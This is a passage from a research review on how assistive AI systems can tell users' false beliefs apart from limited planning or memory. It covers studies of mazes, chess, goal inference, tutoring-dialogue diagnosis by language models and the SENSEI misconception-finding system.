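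Jacob and colleagues then tried to recover the budgets and rewards from the agents' moves. The budget model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice model. The noisy-choice model's fitted β did not differ significantly between the agents, so it did not show whether an agent looked one step ahead or 20.

Jacob and colleagues make clear that these were ideal conditions, because the budget model had itself generated the data. The noisy-choice model was also easy to beat. An agent had only four directions to choose from, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, which is better than the noisy-choice model did. That model valued a first step by the best exit the agent could still reach afterwards, with no penalty for distance, so all directions would have about the same value wherever the agent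 could turn round and come back. The maze result is good evidence that the method can recover a budget if the user really searches in the assumed way, but the 24-point margin is weak evidence about people.

The other two tests used human data. In the colour-naming games, a speaker and a listener saw the same three colours, and the speaker had to describe one so that the listener would pick it. If two of them could be called purple, a thoughtful speaker might call the bluer one "blue". The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about the other player, with zero for someone who uses words only in their ordinary sense. The data covered 46,994 rounds from 948 games.

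In the chess test, the budget was the number of positions examined by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that repeatedly explores promising lines of play and updates its estimates of the moves. A neural network trained on about 6 million human moves provided a first guess at each move and an evaluation of each position. Jacob and colleagues then fitted budgets to groups of players in a smaller set of games.

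| Test | No search | Same budget for everyone | Rival with a fitted setting | Fitted budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, next move | 5% | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, intended colour, players grouped by skill | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, intended colour, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, next move, players grouped by rating | 42.06% | 43.64% | 43.77% | 44.17% |

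In the colour games, fitted budgets hardly changed the predictions, and they did slightly worse than fitted noise when rounds were grouped by difficulty. But the budgets made more sense than the noise settings. The model inferred reasoning about the listener only in the hardest rounds. It treated the weakest pairs of players as entirely literal, and stronger pairs as a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who thought about the listener. This is a modest check because skill was measured by success in the same games, so a pair that chose its words more cleverly would tend both to win more and to get a higher budget.

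In chess, the budget model was compared with a stronger method than the noisy-choice model. This method keeps the amount of search fixed and fits how much each group of players relies on the first guess instead of the search. The budget model's advantage of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about 48 of the 12,040 test moves, which is similar to the sampling error in either score alone. The budget model also did slightly better when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by opponent rating or game speed, though these comparisons reused the same pool of moves. Most of the improvement over no search came from adding any search at all.

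The pattern in the chess budgets is more persuasive than the model's accuracy. Budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, from games of under 30 seconds to games of 25 minutes or more, although nothing in the fitting required larger budgets for stronger players or slower games. The interpretation is still uncertain for strong players, because the model used the same network to judge positions for everyone. A strong player who sees at a glance that a position is good might therefore appear to have searched further than they did.

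These budgets describe groups of players, but an assistant needs to know one person's budget, often at one moment. Jacob and colleagues also did not test the "move right" hint on simulated agents or people. It appears in the caption to a drawing of a maze, as something an assistant could perhaps offer. The study therefore shows that budgets can be estimated in some settings, but not that knowing them improves help.

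A model can also predict chess moves well without estimating a budget. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a neural network on 117 million games, giving it the last 20 moves, the players' ratings and the time left on the clock. It correctly predicted 55.23% of moves, though this figure is not directly comparable with the 44.17% because the games and the amount of training data differed. Including the clock time improved accuracy by 2.38 points and helped at every skill level, which fits the idea that people choose differently when they have less time to think. But the network does not estimate how far ahead the player looked, which an assistant would need to know to point to the next step.

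*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess program that searches longer in positions where people would think longer. Against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by 49 rating points on average, a much smaller gap than for versions with no search or ordinary search. This suggests that varying the length of the search helps a program match human skill, though Allie plays against people and doesn't help them plan.

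### Why noise can't replace a budget

A low β and a small budget both predict bad choices, but in different situations. Suppose L also reaches a second fork, where route B gives a reward of 10 on the first step and has no door. The true values of the two routes are still 2 and 10, so the noisy-choice model predicts the same choice probabilities at both forks, just as it does for the easy and hard mazes with the orange star. Because L looks only one step ahead, L takes A with a probability of 0.881 at the old fork and 0.0003 at the new one.

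If L meets the two forks equally often, L takes A about 44% of the time overall. The best single β is then about 0.03, which predicts 44% at each fork and is badly wrong at both. A planning budget of one step correctly predicts L's choices at both forks. The assistant can also use this budget to work out where to help, since L needs a pointer to the second step at the old fork and no help at the new one.

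Some researchers let β depend on the situation. That would fix the prediction at the new fork, where a β of 1 works well, but not at the old fork, where no β can make L's usual choice of A more likely than the alternative. The assistant would also need experience of each situation to estimate its β, whereas it can apply an estimate of L's budget to new situations. If it knows that L looks one step ahead, it can predict trouble at a fork L has never seen.

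A budget model still needs some noise. Without it, a one-step planner would never take B at the old fork, so one lucky choice of B would rule out a budget of one. The 0.881 allows for slips, and the budget explains the mistakes L makes repeatedly.

### Inferring goals from users who plan partway

Jacob and colleagues estimate a user's computational budget. Other work accounts for limited planning to infer the user's goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a user who plans a little, acts, and then plans again.

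Their bounded planner works as follows:

1. The user draws a random budget, here the maximum number of situations to consider before acting.
2. The user searches for a route to the goal, usually exploring situations that seem cheap to reach and close to the goal. The search is noisy, so the user sometimes explores a worse one.
3. When the goal or the budget is reached, the user adopts the plan found so far, even if it leads only partway.
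4. The user follows that plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens, then draws a new budget and searches again.

The distribution of budgets makes very short and very long searches unlikely. With the settings used in most of the tests, its average is about 38 situations per search.

The observer uses particle filtering, as in the work on forgetting, but here each guess pairs a possible goal with a partial plan. The observer extends a plan only when the user has reached its end, so it never needs the complete solution for every goal. The noisy-choice model, however, needs values for every situation, and in the larger tasks the researchers couldn't compute them reliably even after a million rounds of updating. To get a usable comparison in the gem mazes, they gave the noisy-choice model the situations the agent would visit in advance.

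Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared both models with the judgements of eight people, who watched ten animations of an agent collecting keys and gems and guessed which gem it wanted. In six of the animations, the agent took a poor route or failed. The bounded planner's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human guesses, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-choice model. In one animation, the agent had to turn back for a second key, which showed that it wanted the blue gem. At that point, both the human guesses and the bounded planner's estimates shifted to blue. The noisy-choice model still rated yellow as more likely, because it treats undoing earlier moves as a fairly likely accident.

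This was a pilot study with only eight observers, but later experiments by Alanqary and colleagues support the same conclusion. They added slips and muddled goals to the bounded planner and compared its answers with those of 18 people who watched the gem animations and 27 who watched the lettered blocks. The correlations were 0.88 for the gems and 0.89 for the blocks. When they removed limited planning from the model, its agreement with people fell sharply on the gem animations in which the agent planned badly. They fitted each model's settings to the human answers separately for every animation, so the correlations are probably higher than they would be on new animations.

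Both sets of correlations concern how people interpret someone else's mistakes. The researchers scripted the agent's "planning" when they designed the animations. Observers might share a mistaken theory of how people plan, and a model that matched their judgments would contain the same error.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on five human players, who each produced 30 sequences of moves in both the gem mazes and the lettered blocks. Three-quarters of the way through a sequence, the bounded planner ranked the right goal first in 79% of the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, and in 73% of the block tasks, which had five. Both rates are well above chance, which shows that the method can work on planners it wasn't built to imitate. But the researchers reported no score for the noisy-choice model on the same players, so we can't tell how much the planning limit helped.

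The assumed budget does need to be roughly right. When simulated agents gave up their searches much sooner than the observer assumed, accuracy in the gem mazes fell from 73% to 53%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the agents' more random behaviour, which would be hard to interpret under any assumption. Even so, an assistant that used one typical budget for everybody could do worst with the people who plan least and may need the most help.

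### Budgets that depend on the situation

The same person may look further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) estimated how far ahead people look from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. They trained several planners that shared one reward function but looked different distances ahead. They also trained a network to estimate, from the current situation, how much weight to give each planner when predicting the person's next action.

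On new episodes, this method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers'. A standard method that assumes unlimited look-ahead predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. A more similar method, which used the same planners but kept their weights fixed throughout an episode, predicted 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting the planning distance vary from moment to moment added about three or four points. As in chess, a network trained only to copy people's actions was the most accurate, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

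Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to short-sighted planners for pedestrians and to far-sighted planners for drivers. Both patterns are plausible, since an oncoming car may leave a pedestrian no time to think, while a slow car ahead may prompt a driver to plan how to overtake. But when Kim and colleagues retrained the model, the change in drivers' estimated planning distance was only weakly reproducible, with a reliability between 0.17 and 0.28. That would be a serious problem for an assistant that had to decide at that moment whether to help.

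Each planner also had a learned estimate of what would happen beyond its limit. Similarly, L might take B without looking two steps ahead, having learned that doors usually lead somewhere good. So a short planning distance does not necessarily mean that the person ignores the future. Kim and colleagues call their measure a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting the same people under time pressure, which should change the estimated distance if the measure is right.

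### Tasks that reveal the budget

The assistant can tell from the fork whether a user plans one step ahead or at least two, but not how far beyond two. Someone who looks two steps ahead and someone who looks 20 both take B. To tell two steps from three, the assistant would need to see a choice in which the reward lies three steps away.

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) look for tasks that make such differences visible. They score each task by its expected information gain, which is how much watching someone do the task should reduce the observer's uncertainty. If L is equally likely to look one or two steps ahead, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. Seeing L's choice at the fork removes about 0.72 of a bit on average. The same choice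 would not reduce uncertainty about whether L looks two or three steps ahead.

Dubey and colleagues' own tasks use branching trees with hidden rewards. The user can pay 1 to uncover a reward before choosing a path, so the observer sees which parts of the tree the user examined as well as the final choice. They simulated users with different planning distances and memory capacities, and found that no single tree was best for every purpose. They also trained a network to predict how informative a tree would be. Its rankings were similar to those from the exact calculation and took far less computation. An assistant could use such a method to choose practice problems, but it would be harder to use during ordinary work, when the user's task determines what the assistant sees.

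### Assistants that use the estimate

Some recent assistants estimate a user's limit and adjust their help to it, though so far with simulated users. For example, Zhu and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in the T-shaped maze and built an assistant that uses it. "Choosing the help when the diagnosis is uncertain" describes that assistant.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) studies a person and a robot controlling the same machine. The researchers measure the person's limit by how many rounds of reasoning the person does about the robot, similar to the budget in the colour games. At level 0, the person steers as if the robot weren't there. The robot has a best response to that behaviour, a person at the next level responds to that robot, and so on. The researchers compute these strategies in advance.

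As they work together, the robot compares the machine's actual movement with the movement a person at each level would have caused. It gives recent movements more weight so that its estimate can change if the person's behavior does. It then picks the action with the best expected performance across all the levels, weighted by their probabilities. In simulations of a standard control problem, this performed better over the whole task than responding only to the most likely level or averaging the responses stored for each level.

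The simulated people behaved according to the levels on the robot's list, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for people who behave differently. The levels can also reflect what a person knows, not only how much they can compute. A person who steers as if the robot weren't there might be unable to think the interaction through, or might not know that the robot will help.

In their work on proposals, Zhu and colleagues estimate a different limit: how hard the user finds it to check a suggestion. Their simulated user decides whether to accept a change by weighing its benefit against the effort of evaluating it:

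P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [benefit − ρ × g(d)])).

Here d is the size of the change, g(d) is how much harder larger changes are to check, ρ is how strongly this difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how consistently the user responds to the difference. The assistant learns about ρ from what the user accepts and rejects.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a benefit equal to the size of the change, a difficulty equal to its square, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. A change of size 1 has a benefit of 1 and a checking penalty of 0.5, so the user accepts it 62% of the time. At size 2 the benefit and the penalty are equal, and acceptance falls to 50%. At size 3 acceptance is only 18%, but the assistant learns most about ρ from suggestions of about this size. Small changes are so easy to check that even a user with a high ρ would often accept them, and almost everyone rejects very large ones. An assistant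 that only suggests changes the user will probably accept may therefore be slow to learn what the user can evaluate.

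## Judging which explanation the evidence supports

An assistant that estimates only beliefs will attribute a false belief to L, and one that estimates only planning budgets will attribute a short budget to F. To choose between the two explanations, an assistant has to consider both and compare how probable each makes the user's behaviour. F chooses route A with probability 0.731, and L does so with probability 0.881. An assistant that starts with equal odds and sees the user choose A ends up 55% sure that the user is L, so the choice is almost no help in distinguishing the two.

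### A door that separates the two

Suppose the user then comes to another door of the same make, with a reward of 10 directly behind it and a reward of 2 elsewhere. Under L, the user sees the 10, because it is only one step away, and values the door at 10. Under F, the user still gives the door a 0.1 chance of opening and values it at 1. The probability of avoiding the door is therefore 0.731 under F and 0.0003 under L, so avoiding it favours F by about 2,200 to 1. Going through favours L by 3.7 to 1 (0.9997 against 0.269) and, together with the earlier choice of A, gives L a probability of about 0.82.

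A user who avoids the door is almost certainly F, but there is still nearly a one in five chance that a user who goes through it is F. Observing the user at a second or third door might not help much, because F has now seen one door open and may no longer doubt that the next one will.

Even so, the new door is a far better test than the old fork. It should remove about 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.03 bits for the fork, by the measure Dubey and colleagues use to choose tasks.

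A single door still isn't enough to tell whether a user has both false beliefs and limited computation. The table gives the probability that each user settles for the reward of 2. It also adds a route with two steps and no door.

| Where the reward of 10 is | F | L | Someone with both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps away, past a door (the old fork) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| One step away, behind a door | 0.731 | 0.0003 | 0.731 |
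| Two steps away, with no door | 0.0003 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Someone with both faults avoids the new door as often as F does. The assistant could correctly conclude that this person distrusts doors and still wrongly assume that they plan well. If it told them that the door opens, they would still take route A. The route without a door exposes the planning fault because beliefs about doors don't affect it. In ordinary use, though, the assistant can't build such routes and has to wait until the user meets one.

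### Why behaviour can't reveal both wants and mistakes

So far the assistant has assumed that the user wants the 10, which may not be true of D. Suppose D's private reason makes route B worth nothing to D but doesn't apply to other doors. D then takes A with probability 0.881 and goes through the new door with probability 0.9997, exactly as L does. If D instead dislikes doors so much that a reward of 10 behind any of them is worth only 1, D behaves exactly like F.

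In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A pair fits the person if the planner, given that reward function, produces what the person does. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because each one fits when paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

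Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and would act the same way whatever the rewards were. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do and chooses perfectly. In a third, they hate everything they do and always pick the action they like least. All three match the person's behaviour in every situation, so watching for longer can't rule them out. Even if an assistant could predict the person perfectly, whatever it did, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

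Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations are among the simplest because they contain little more than the behaviour and a few lines of code. A realistic explanation has to contain more, such as how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. 
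Simplicity can't even be used to tell a person's wants from their exact opposite, because reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and the program about as long.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and the arguments for this are informal. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is very short.

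An assistant can escape the result only by making assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The estimators in the previous two sections also depend on normative assumptions. Reddy and colleagues watch users on tasks whose rewards the researchers know, and Jacob and colleagues assume that all players want the same things. At the new door, the assistant assumes that the user values the rewards at 10 and 2, and that the only possible faults are F's and L's.

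Even if the assistant knows a person's rewards, it still has to separate what the person believes from how they search, because a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers everything between rewards and actions, including both false beliefs and short planning. To separate them, the assistant needs assumptions about how people search. F and L are easy to tell apart at the new door because L is assumed to use every fact L knows about the next step, which real people may not do.

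### Facts that people know but don't use

Reddy and colleagues concede that people who know the real dynamics perfectly may lack the computation to plan with them and may use a simplified model instead. Such people act as though they believed that model. Suppose user S knows that the doors open but, to save effort, plans as if they were part of the wall. S values anything behind a door at 0, so S takes route A with a probability of 0.881 and avoids the new door with the same probability. If the assistant's list contains only F and L, the assistant will take this behavior as overwhelming evidence of a false belief, even though S would say, if asked, that the door opens.

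People do leave out facts that are in plain view. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, gave 161 people 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they asked how aware the person had been of every obstacle. They predicted the answers by scoring each possible simplified model of a maze:

value = U − C.

U is the reward the person would actually get by following the best plan made with the simplified model, and C is the number of obstacles in the model. A good simplified model therefore keeps the obstacles that affect the route and drops the rest.

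People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula kept. This alone could mean that they remembered whatever lay near their path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. They showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The formula predicted these memories too. It still helped predict them after the researchers accounted for what other people remembered when they only looked at the patterns or followed a marked trail without planning.

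This is good evidence that people simplify, but weaker evidence that simplifying leads them into serious mistakes. By the formula, S should keep the door, because including it raises the real reward from 2 to 10 and the formula subtracts only 1 for the extra thinking. Leaving the door out would make sense only if the formula subtracted more than 8. Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good simplification. Their own program tries every combination of obstacles, so with seven obstacles it makes 128 plans, which is more work than making one plan that includes them all.

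Habits of attention could lead people to worse simplifications. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, suggest that someone who has mostly driven in southern California may habitually ignore ice. They added such habits to the theory and simulated drivers on a small grid, where ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crossed only the safer of two icy patches, while a driver with a strong habit crossed both and risked hitting parked cars. But someone who believed ice was only slightly slippery might also cross just the safer patch, and someone who believed it was never slippery would cross both, so we can't tell from the route alone whether a driver doesn't know how slippery ice is or knows but fails to take it into account.

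If the assistant can assume that drivers know about ice, it can estimate their habits. Banerjee and colleagues did this for 1,000 simulated drivers and recovered the habits for ice and traffic cones fairly well. They had more trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers attended to the cars whatever their habit, so the habit had little effect on their behaviour.

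They also tried to explain a driver who ignored ice as someone who paid full attention but had unusual wants, such as a liking for ice. This explanation worked badly even after they fitted the strength of the liking, the amount of noise and the discount on later rewards. The fitted driver sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly crossed one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. So a particular family of explanations can fail, even though some reward function and planner will always fit. When the best explanation on its list fits poorly, an assistant has reason to suspect that the list omits the real cause.

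The inventory task in "Doing the planning for the user" raises the same difficulty as S, because a computational shortcut there looks like a belief.

### Telling the user the fact

Even if S acts like someone with a false belief, one reason to find out which fault S has is that users with different faults should respond differently to help. The assistant could say "that door opens" and see which route S takes at the old fork. The table gives the probability of taking route A, assuming that F believes the assistant and that L looks no further ahead than before.

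| User | Before | Just after hearing that the door opens | A week later, with no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, who doubts that the door opens | 0.731 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| L, who looks one step ahead | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| S, who leaves the door out of the plan | 0.881 | 0.0003 | 0.881 |

A user who still takes A after hearing the fact is about 2,600 times more likely to be L than F. Switching to B favours F over L by about 8 to 1, but S switches too, because the remark serves as a reminder, which S may need again next time. False beliefs and limited computation therefore still differ in what help works and how long it lasts, but an assistant can't always tell them apart from what the user did before it spoke.

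The test is weaker if F does not trust the assistant. If the remark raises F's estimate only from 0.1 to 0.15, F still takes A with probability 0.62, and the evidence for L over F falls from 2,600:1 to about 1.4:1. L may also infer more from the remark than the assistant intended. People usually mention a door for a reason, so L may wonder what is behind it, look a second step ahead and switch to B. The assistant would then mistake L for F. It could make the opposite mistake with forgetful users. The most forgetful users that Zhu and colleagues simulate forget a sighting at once, so they could believe a reminder and still act as though they had never received it.

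D also stays on A after hearing that the door opens. To tell D from L, the assistant could then point out the reward on the second step, which should change L's choice but not D's. If the user still prefers A, the assistant can reasonably conclude that they want A. This conclusion also rests on a normative assumption, that people who know the facts and have seen the result of the planning choose what they want.

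Teaching experiments also suggest caution in interpreting how a person responds to help. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), neither a language model's explanations of each student's errors nor generic explanations reliably improved learning more than showing the correct answer. A tutor that stepped in after each error and guided the student back to the right answer did improve learning. A student who repeats a mistake after an explanation may therefore still have the misconception it addressed.

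The assistant also has to judge correctly whether the help worked. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) measured how often students solved a new problem after tutoring by small language models. The success rate was 42.1% when answers had to match the expected answer exactly, but 81.3% when a language model calibrated to human judgment marked the same conversations. An assistant that required exact matches would wrongly conclude that many students had not responded to the help.

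### What users say and where they look

When someone's actions fit several explanations, what they say can show which one is right. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* gives the example of a player who keeps pushing an object. The player might be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a wrong belief. The researchers had 64 people talk while they played 25 games, and reminded them to keep talking after about 10 seconds of silence. They compared what the players said and did with the games' code.

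"One mistake, two explanations" separates players' mistakes into wrong beliefs about a mechanism, failed plans, and execution errors, in which a player's input differed from what the player meant to do. Players corrected 73% of their wrong beliefs, recovered from 91% of their failed plans and corrected 134 of 136 execution errors (99%). It makes sense that execution errors are the easiest to correct. One player, for example, clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing happened and adjusted the click. A false belief can last much longer if the player's moves happen to work anyway.

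These correction rates are probably too high, because the researchers kept only games that players completed. Someone who gave up because of a false belief wouldn't appear in the data. Fifteen wrong beliefs are also too few to give a precise rate.

The categories don't match F and L neatly either. One player planned to put an orange object in place and then move a yellow one, but moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. The researchers use this as an example of a failed plan, but the plan failed because the player didn't know the objects moved together. Telling the player this beforehand could have prevented the mistake, as it would for someone with a false belief. So not every failed plan is a case of limited computation.

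People also hold beliefs they don't put into words. The researchers found 593 wrong beliefs about mechanisms in 119 successful games by language-model agents, compared with 15 in 144 games by people. They suggest that part of the difference arises because the models record their reasoning as explicit claims, which are easy to check. If F hasn't mentioned the door, an assistant shouldn't take that as evidence that F trusts it. On 79 other occasions, players said they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation of their own. They had no false belief to diagnose, and an assistant could have told them the rule.

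Where a person looks can help when they say nothing. In another version of their experiment, Ho and colleagues hid the obstacles until participants hovered the mouse over them. People were more likely to inspect the obstacles that the formula kept, and inspected them for longer. At the old fork, F should look at what lies beyond the door before rejecting it, while L and S should not look that far. At the new door, L should look and go through, while S should still ignore it. Together, where they look and what they choose could distinguish the three users before the assistant says anything.

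The time a person takes to choose is harder to interpret. A long pause at the fork could mean that L is starting to search further or that F is wondering whether the door will open. How the person's choices change when they have more time may be more useful. Extra time could let L reach the second step, but it gives F no new information about the door. Jacob and colleagues estimated chess budgets that rose with the time available, which fits this prediction for L. They didn't test whether the choices of players with false beliefs stayed the same.

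### Slips and misconceptions in tutoring

Tutors make a similar judgment when they decide whether a pupil's wrong answer comes from a misconception, which is a false belief about the subject, or from a slip while using the right method. An arithmetic slip is more like pressing the wrong button than like L's short planning, but studies of tutoring can still show how well language models distinguish a false belief from another cause.

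Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 transcripts of 100 moments from maths tutoring sessions and asked them to choose the cause of each pupil's difficulty. The options included a procedural slip and a conceptual gap, such as believing that zero times a number equals that number. The models could also answer that the transcript didn't contain enough information. Two researchers had labelled the same moments separately, then discussed the 29 on which they disagreed.

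The models recognised only 22% of the slips and called 61% of them conceptual gaps. The sample contained just six slips, so these figures come from 18 judgments across the three models. But a conceptual gap was also the models' most common wrong answer for every other cause.

The models also gave diagnoses without enough evidence. The researchers had judged 21 of the moments impossible to diagnose, but the models agreed in only 40% of their judgments on these and named a conceptual gap in 35%. In one case, the recording cut off before the pupil had finished a division, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

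Asking several models didn't help. Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the researchers' final labels. A majority vote scored 0.57, and a stronger Gemini model with maximum reasoning scored 0.59. An assistant that treated agreement among models as confirmation would therefore be too confident. The two researchers also scored only 0.59 with each other before their discussion, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the transcripts, which leave out the pupil's written work and tone of voice.

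A system that looks only for misconceptions can't correct this bias. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) use one language model to suggest misconceptions that might explain a conversation, select the suggestions most similar to the conversation, and use a second language model to rank them. This method did better than their baseline models. They also found that models with extra training on the task could beat larger commercial ones. But the top-ranked misconception may still be wrong for a pupil who only slipped, just as the best-fitting false belief is wrong for L.

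Teachers can instead supply the diagnosis in advance. *From Explanation to Diagnosis* (Jin, Dass and Goel, 2026) describes an AI coach that looks up each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a set of records. Each record gives the type of error, the belief or missing knowledge behind it, and suitable feedback. The records covered 22 wrong answers, four of which the researchers classed as slips. On a scale from 0 to 2, raters scored the coach's feedback 1.50 for addressing the specific mistake, compared with 0.95 without the records.

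The coach found a record for every answer, but this shows only that the lookup worked. If one student ticks a wrong option because of a misconception and another ticks it by accident, the coach will give both the same diagnosis. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether the feedback helped students learn.

All of these methods are most useful after a wrong answer. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) points out that a faulty method can also produce a correct answer, which leaves most systems without the signal they use to find misconceptions. Similarly, F makes the right choice at the old fork when the reward behind the door rises to 30. An assistant that examined only mistakes would ignore that choice, although it helps narrow down what F believes.

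## Supplying the missing information

When a false belief has caused a mistake, an assistant can correct the belief and leave the choice to the user. For example, it can tell F that the door opens. The assistant has to work out which fact F is missing and when to mention it, and F has to believe it.

### Finding the faulty piece of knowledge

Hiranaka and colleagues built a system called SENSEI to find the missing fact. It is designed to choose the message that minimises the user's expected regret on future tasks, where regret is how much worse the user does than an expert. At the fork, F's regret is 8 before hearing about the door and 0 afterwards. SENSEI can't measure future regret when it chooses a message, so it instead tries to reduce the number of pieces of knowledge on which the user still differs from the expert.

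To count such pieces, SENSEI needs the expert's knowledge written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A PDDL description has one block that lists the objects and their types, and a block for each action that gives its conditions and effects. SENSEI treats each block as a component that the user may have right or wrong. Someone who confuses the salt with the sugar has a faulty object block, while someone who doesn't know that a metal brush scratches a pan has a faulty block for cleaning.

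The system compares the user's plan with an expert's plan for the same task:

1. A language model trained on program code converts both plans, and every block of the expert's knowledge, into lists of numbers called embeddings.
2. A localisation network takes one block at a time, together with the two plans, and estimates the probability that the user's version of that block differs from the expert's. It flags the block if the probability is above 0.5.
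3. An editor network estimates how to turn the expert's version of a flagged block into the user's.
4. A decoder turns the result back into PDDL, so that a person can read what the user seems to believe.

The third step uses the formula

ê = e + g × Δ,

where e is the embedding of the expert's block, Δ is the change that the editor proposes, and g is 1 for a flagged block and 0 for any other. The system therefore assumes that the user agrees with the expert wherever the localisation network finds no fault. For F, it should flag the block for opening the door and rewrite it so that pushing the door doesn't open it. The descriptions contain no probabilities, so the system can't represent F's belief that the door has a 0.1 chance of opening.

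A user may have several misconceptions at once, and there are too many combinations to collect examples of each. Hiranaka and colleagues trained the system only on simulated users with one misconception and tested it on users with two or three. To prepare it for these users, they blended the embeddings of two users' plans during training and taught the localisation network to flag the faults of both. In a breakfast-cooking task, the system found and reconstructed 76% of misconceptions with blending and 22% without it.

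### What the simulations showed

Hiranaka and colleagues tested SENSEI on three tasks: cooking breakfast, making soup in a version of the game Overcooked, and collecting samples with a planetary rover. They scored it on recall, the share of real gaps that it found and reconstructed correctly, and on precision, the share of its corrections that addressed a real gap and were right. The F1 score in the table combines the two and is high only if both are high.

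| Method | Breakfast | Overcooked | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENSEI | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.561 |
| Random guesses among the blocks that were faulty in training | 0.324 | 0.462 | 0.282 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.107 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0 |

Much stronger language models have since replaced the three in the table, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The three were also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because they had no training on the task and had to reproduce the faulty block with exactly the right logic. When Hiranaka and colleagues accepted any explanation that described the right misconception, GPT-5.2's score on Overcooked rose from 0.076 to 0.193.

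The random guesses are a more informative comparison than the language models. Only seven of the 51 Overcooked blocks were ever faulty, and guessing among those seven scored 0.462. Much of SENSEI's lead over the language models could therefore come from having a short list of likely mistakes. Its lead over the random guesses shows that it also used information from the user's plan. SENSEI may have scored lower on the rover task because the training data contained only 13 plans for that task, compared with 550 for breakfast.

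Nearly all of SENSEI's errors came from the localisation network. When that network flagged a faulty block, the editor reconstructed the user's version correctly at least 97% of the time. But when the network flagged a sound block, the editor almost always produced a misconception the user didn't have. An assistant built this way therefore can't rely on the editor to catch the localisation network's mistakes.

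### Correcting twenty people

Hiranaka and colleagues then tried the system on 20 people playing the soup game, after inducing two misconceptions in each player. Some didn't know that pressing a key in front of a locked door opens it, and others didn't know that tomatoes or dishes must be picked up in a special, careful way. After a first attempt, the players read SENSEI's tips and tried again.

The system corrected 89.5% of the gaps, with a precision of 0.555. As in the simulations, a gap counted as corrected if the system identified it and reconstructed the player's version of it. The evidence that players then acted differently is that their plans overlapped more with the expert's. The overlap, measured as the number of steps in both plans divided by the number in either, rose from 0.736 to 0.844.

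Players reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips per session and 1.64 unhelpful ones, which told them things they already knew. They still rated the tips 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness and only 2.27 out of 5 for annoyance. In a short game, an unnecessary tip takes a few seconds to read, but it could do much more harm if it interrupted someone who was driving.

The results are promising, but no group played twice without tips, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also wrote the tips for each misconception in advance, so the study tested whether the system could pick the right tip from a short list, not whether it could explain a mistake nobody had foreseen.

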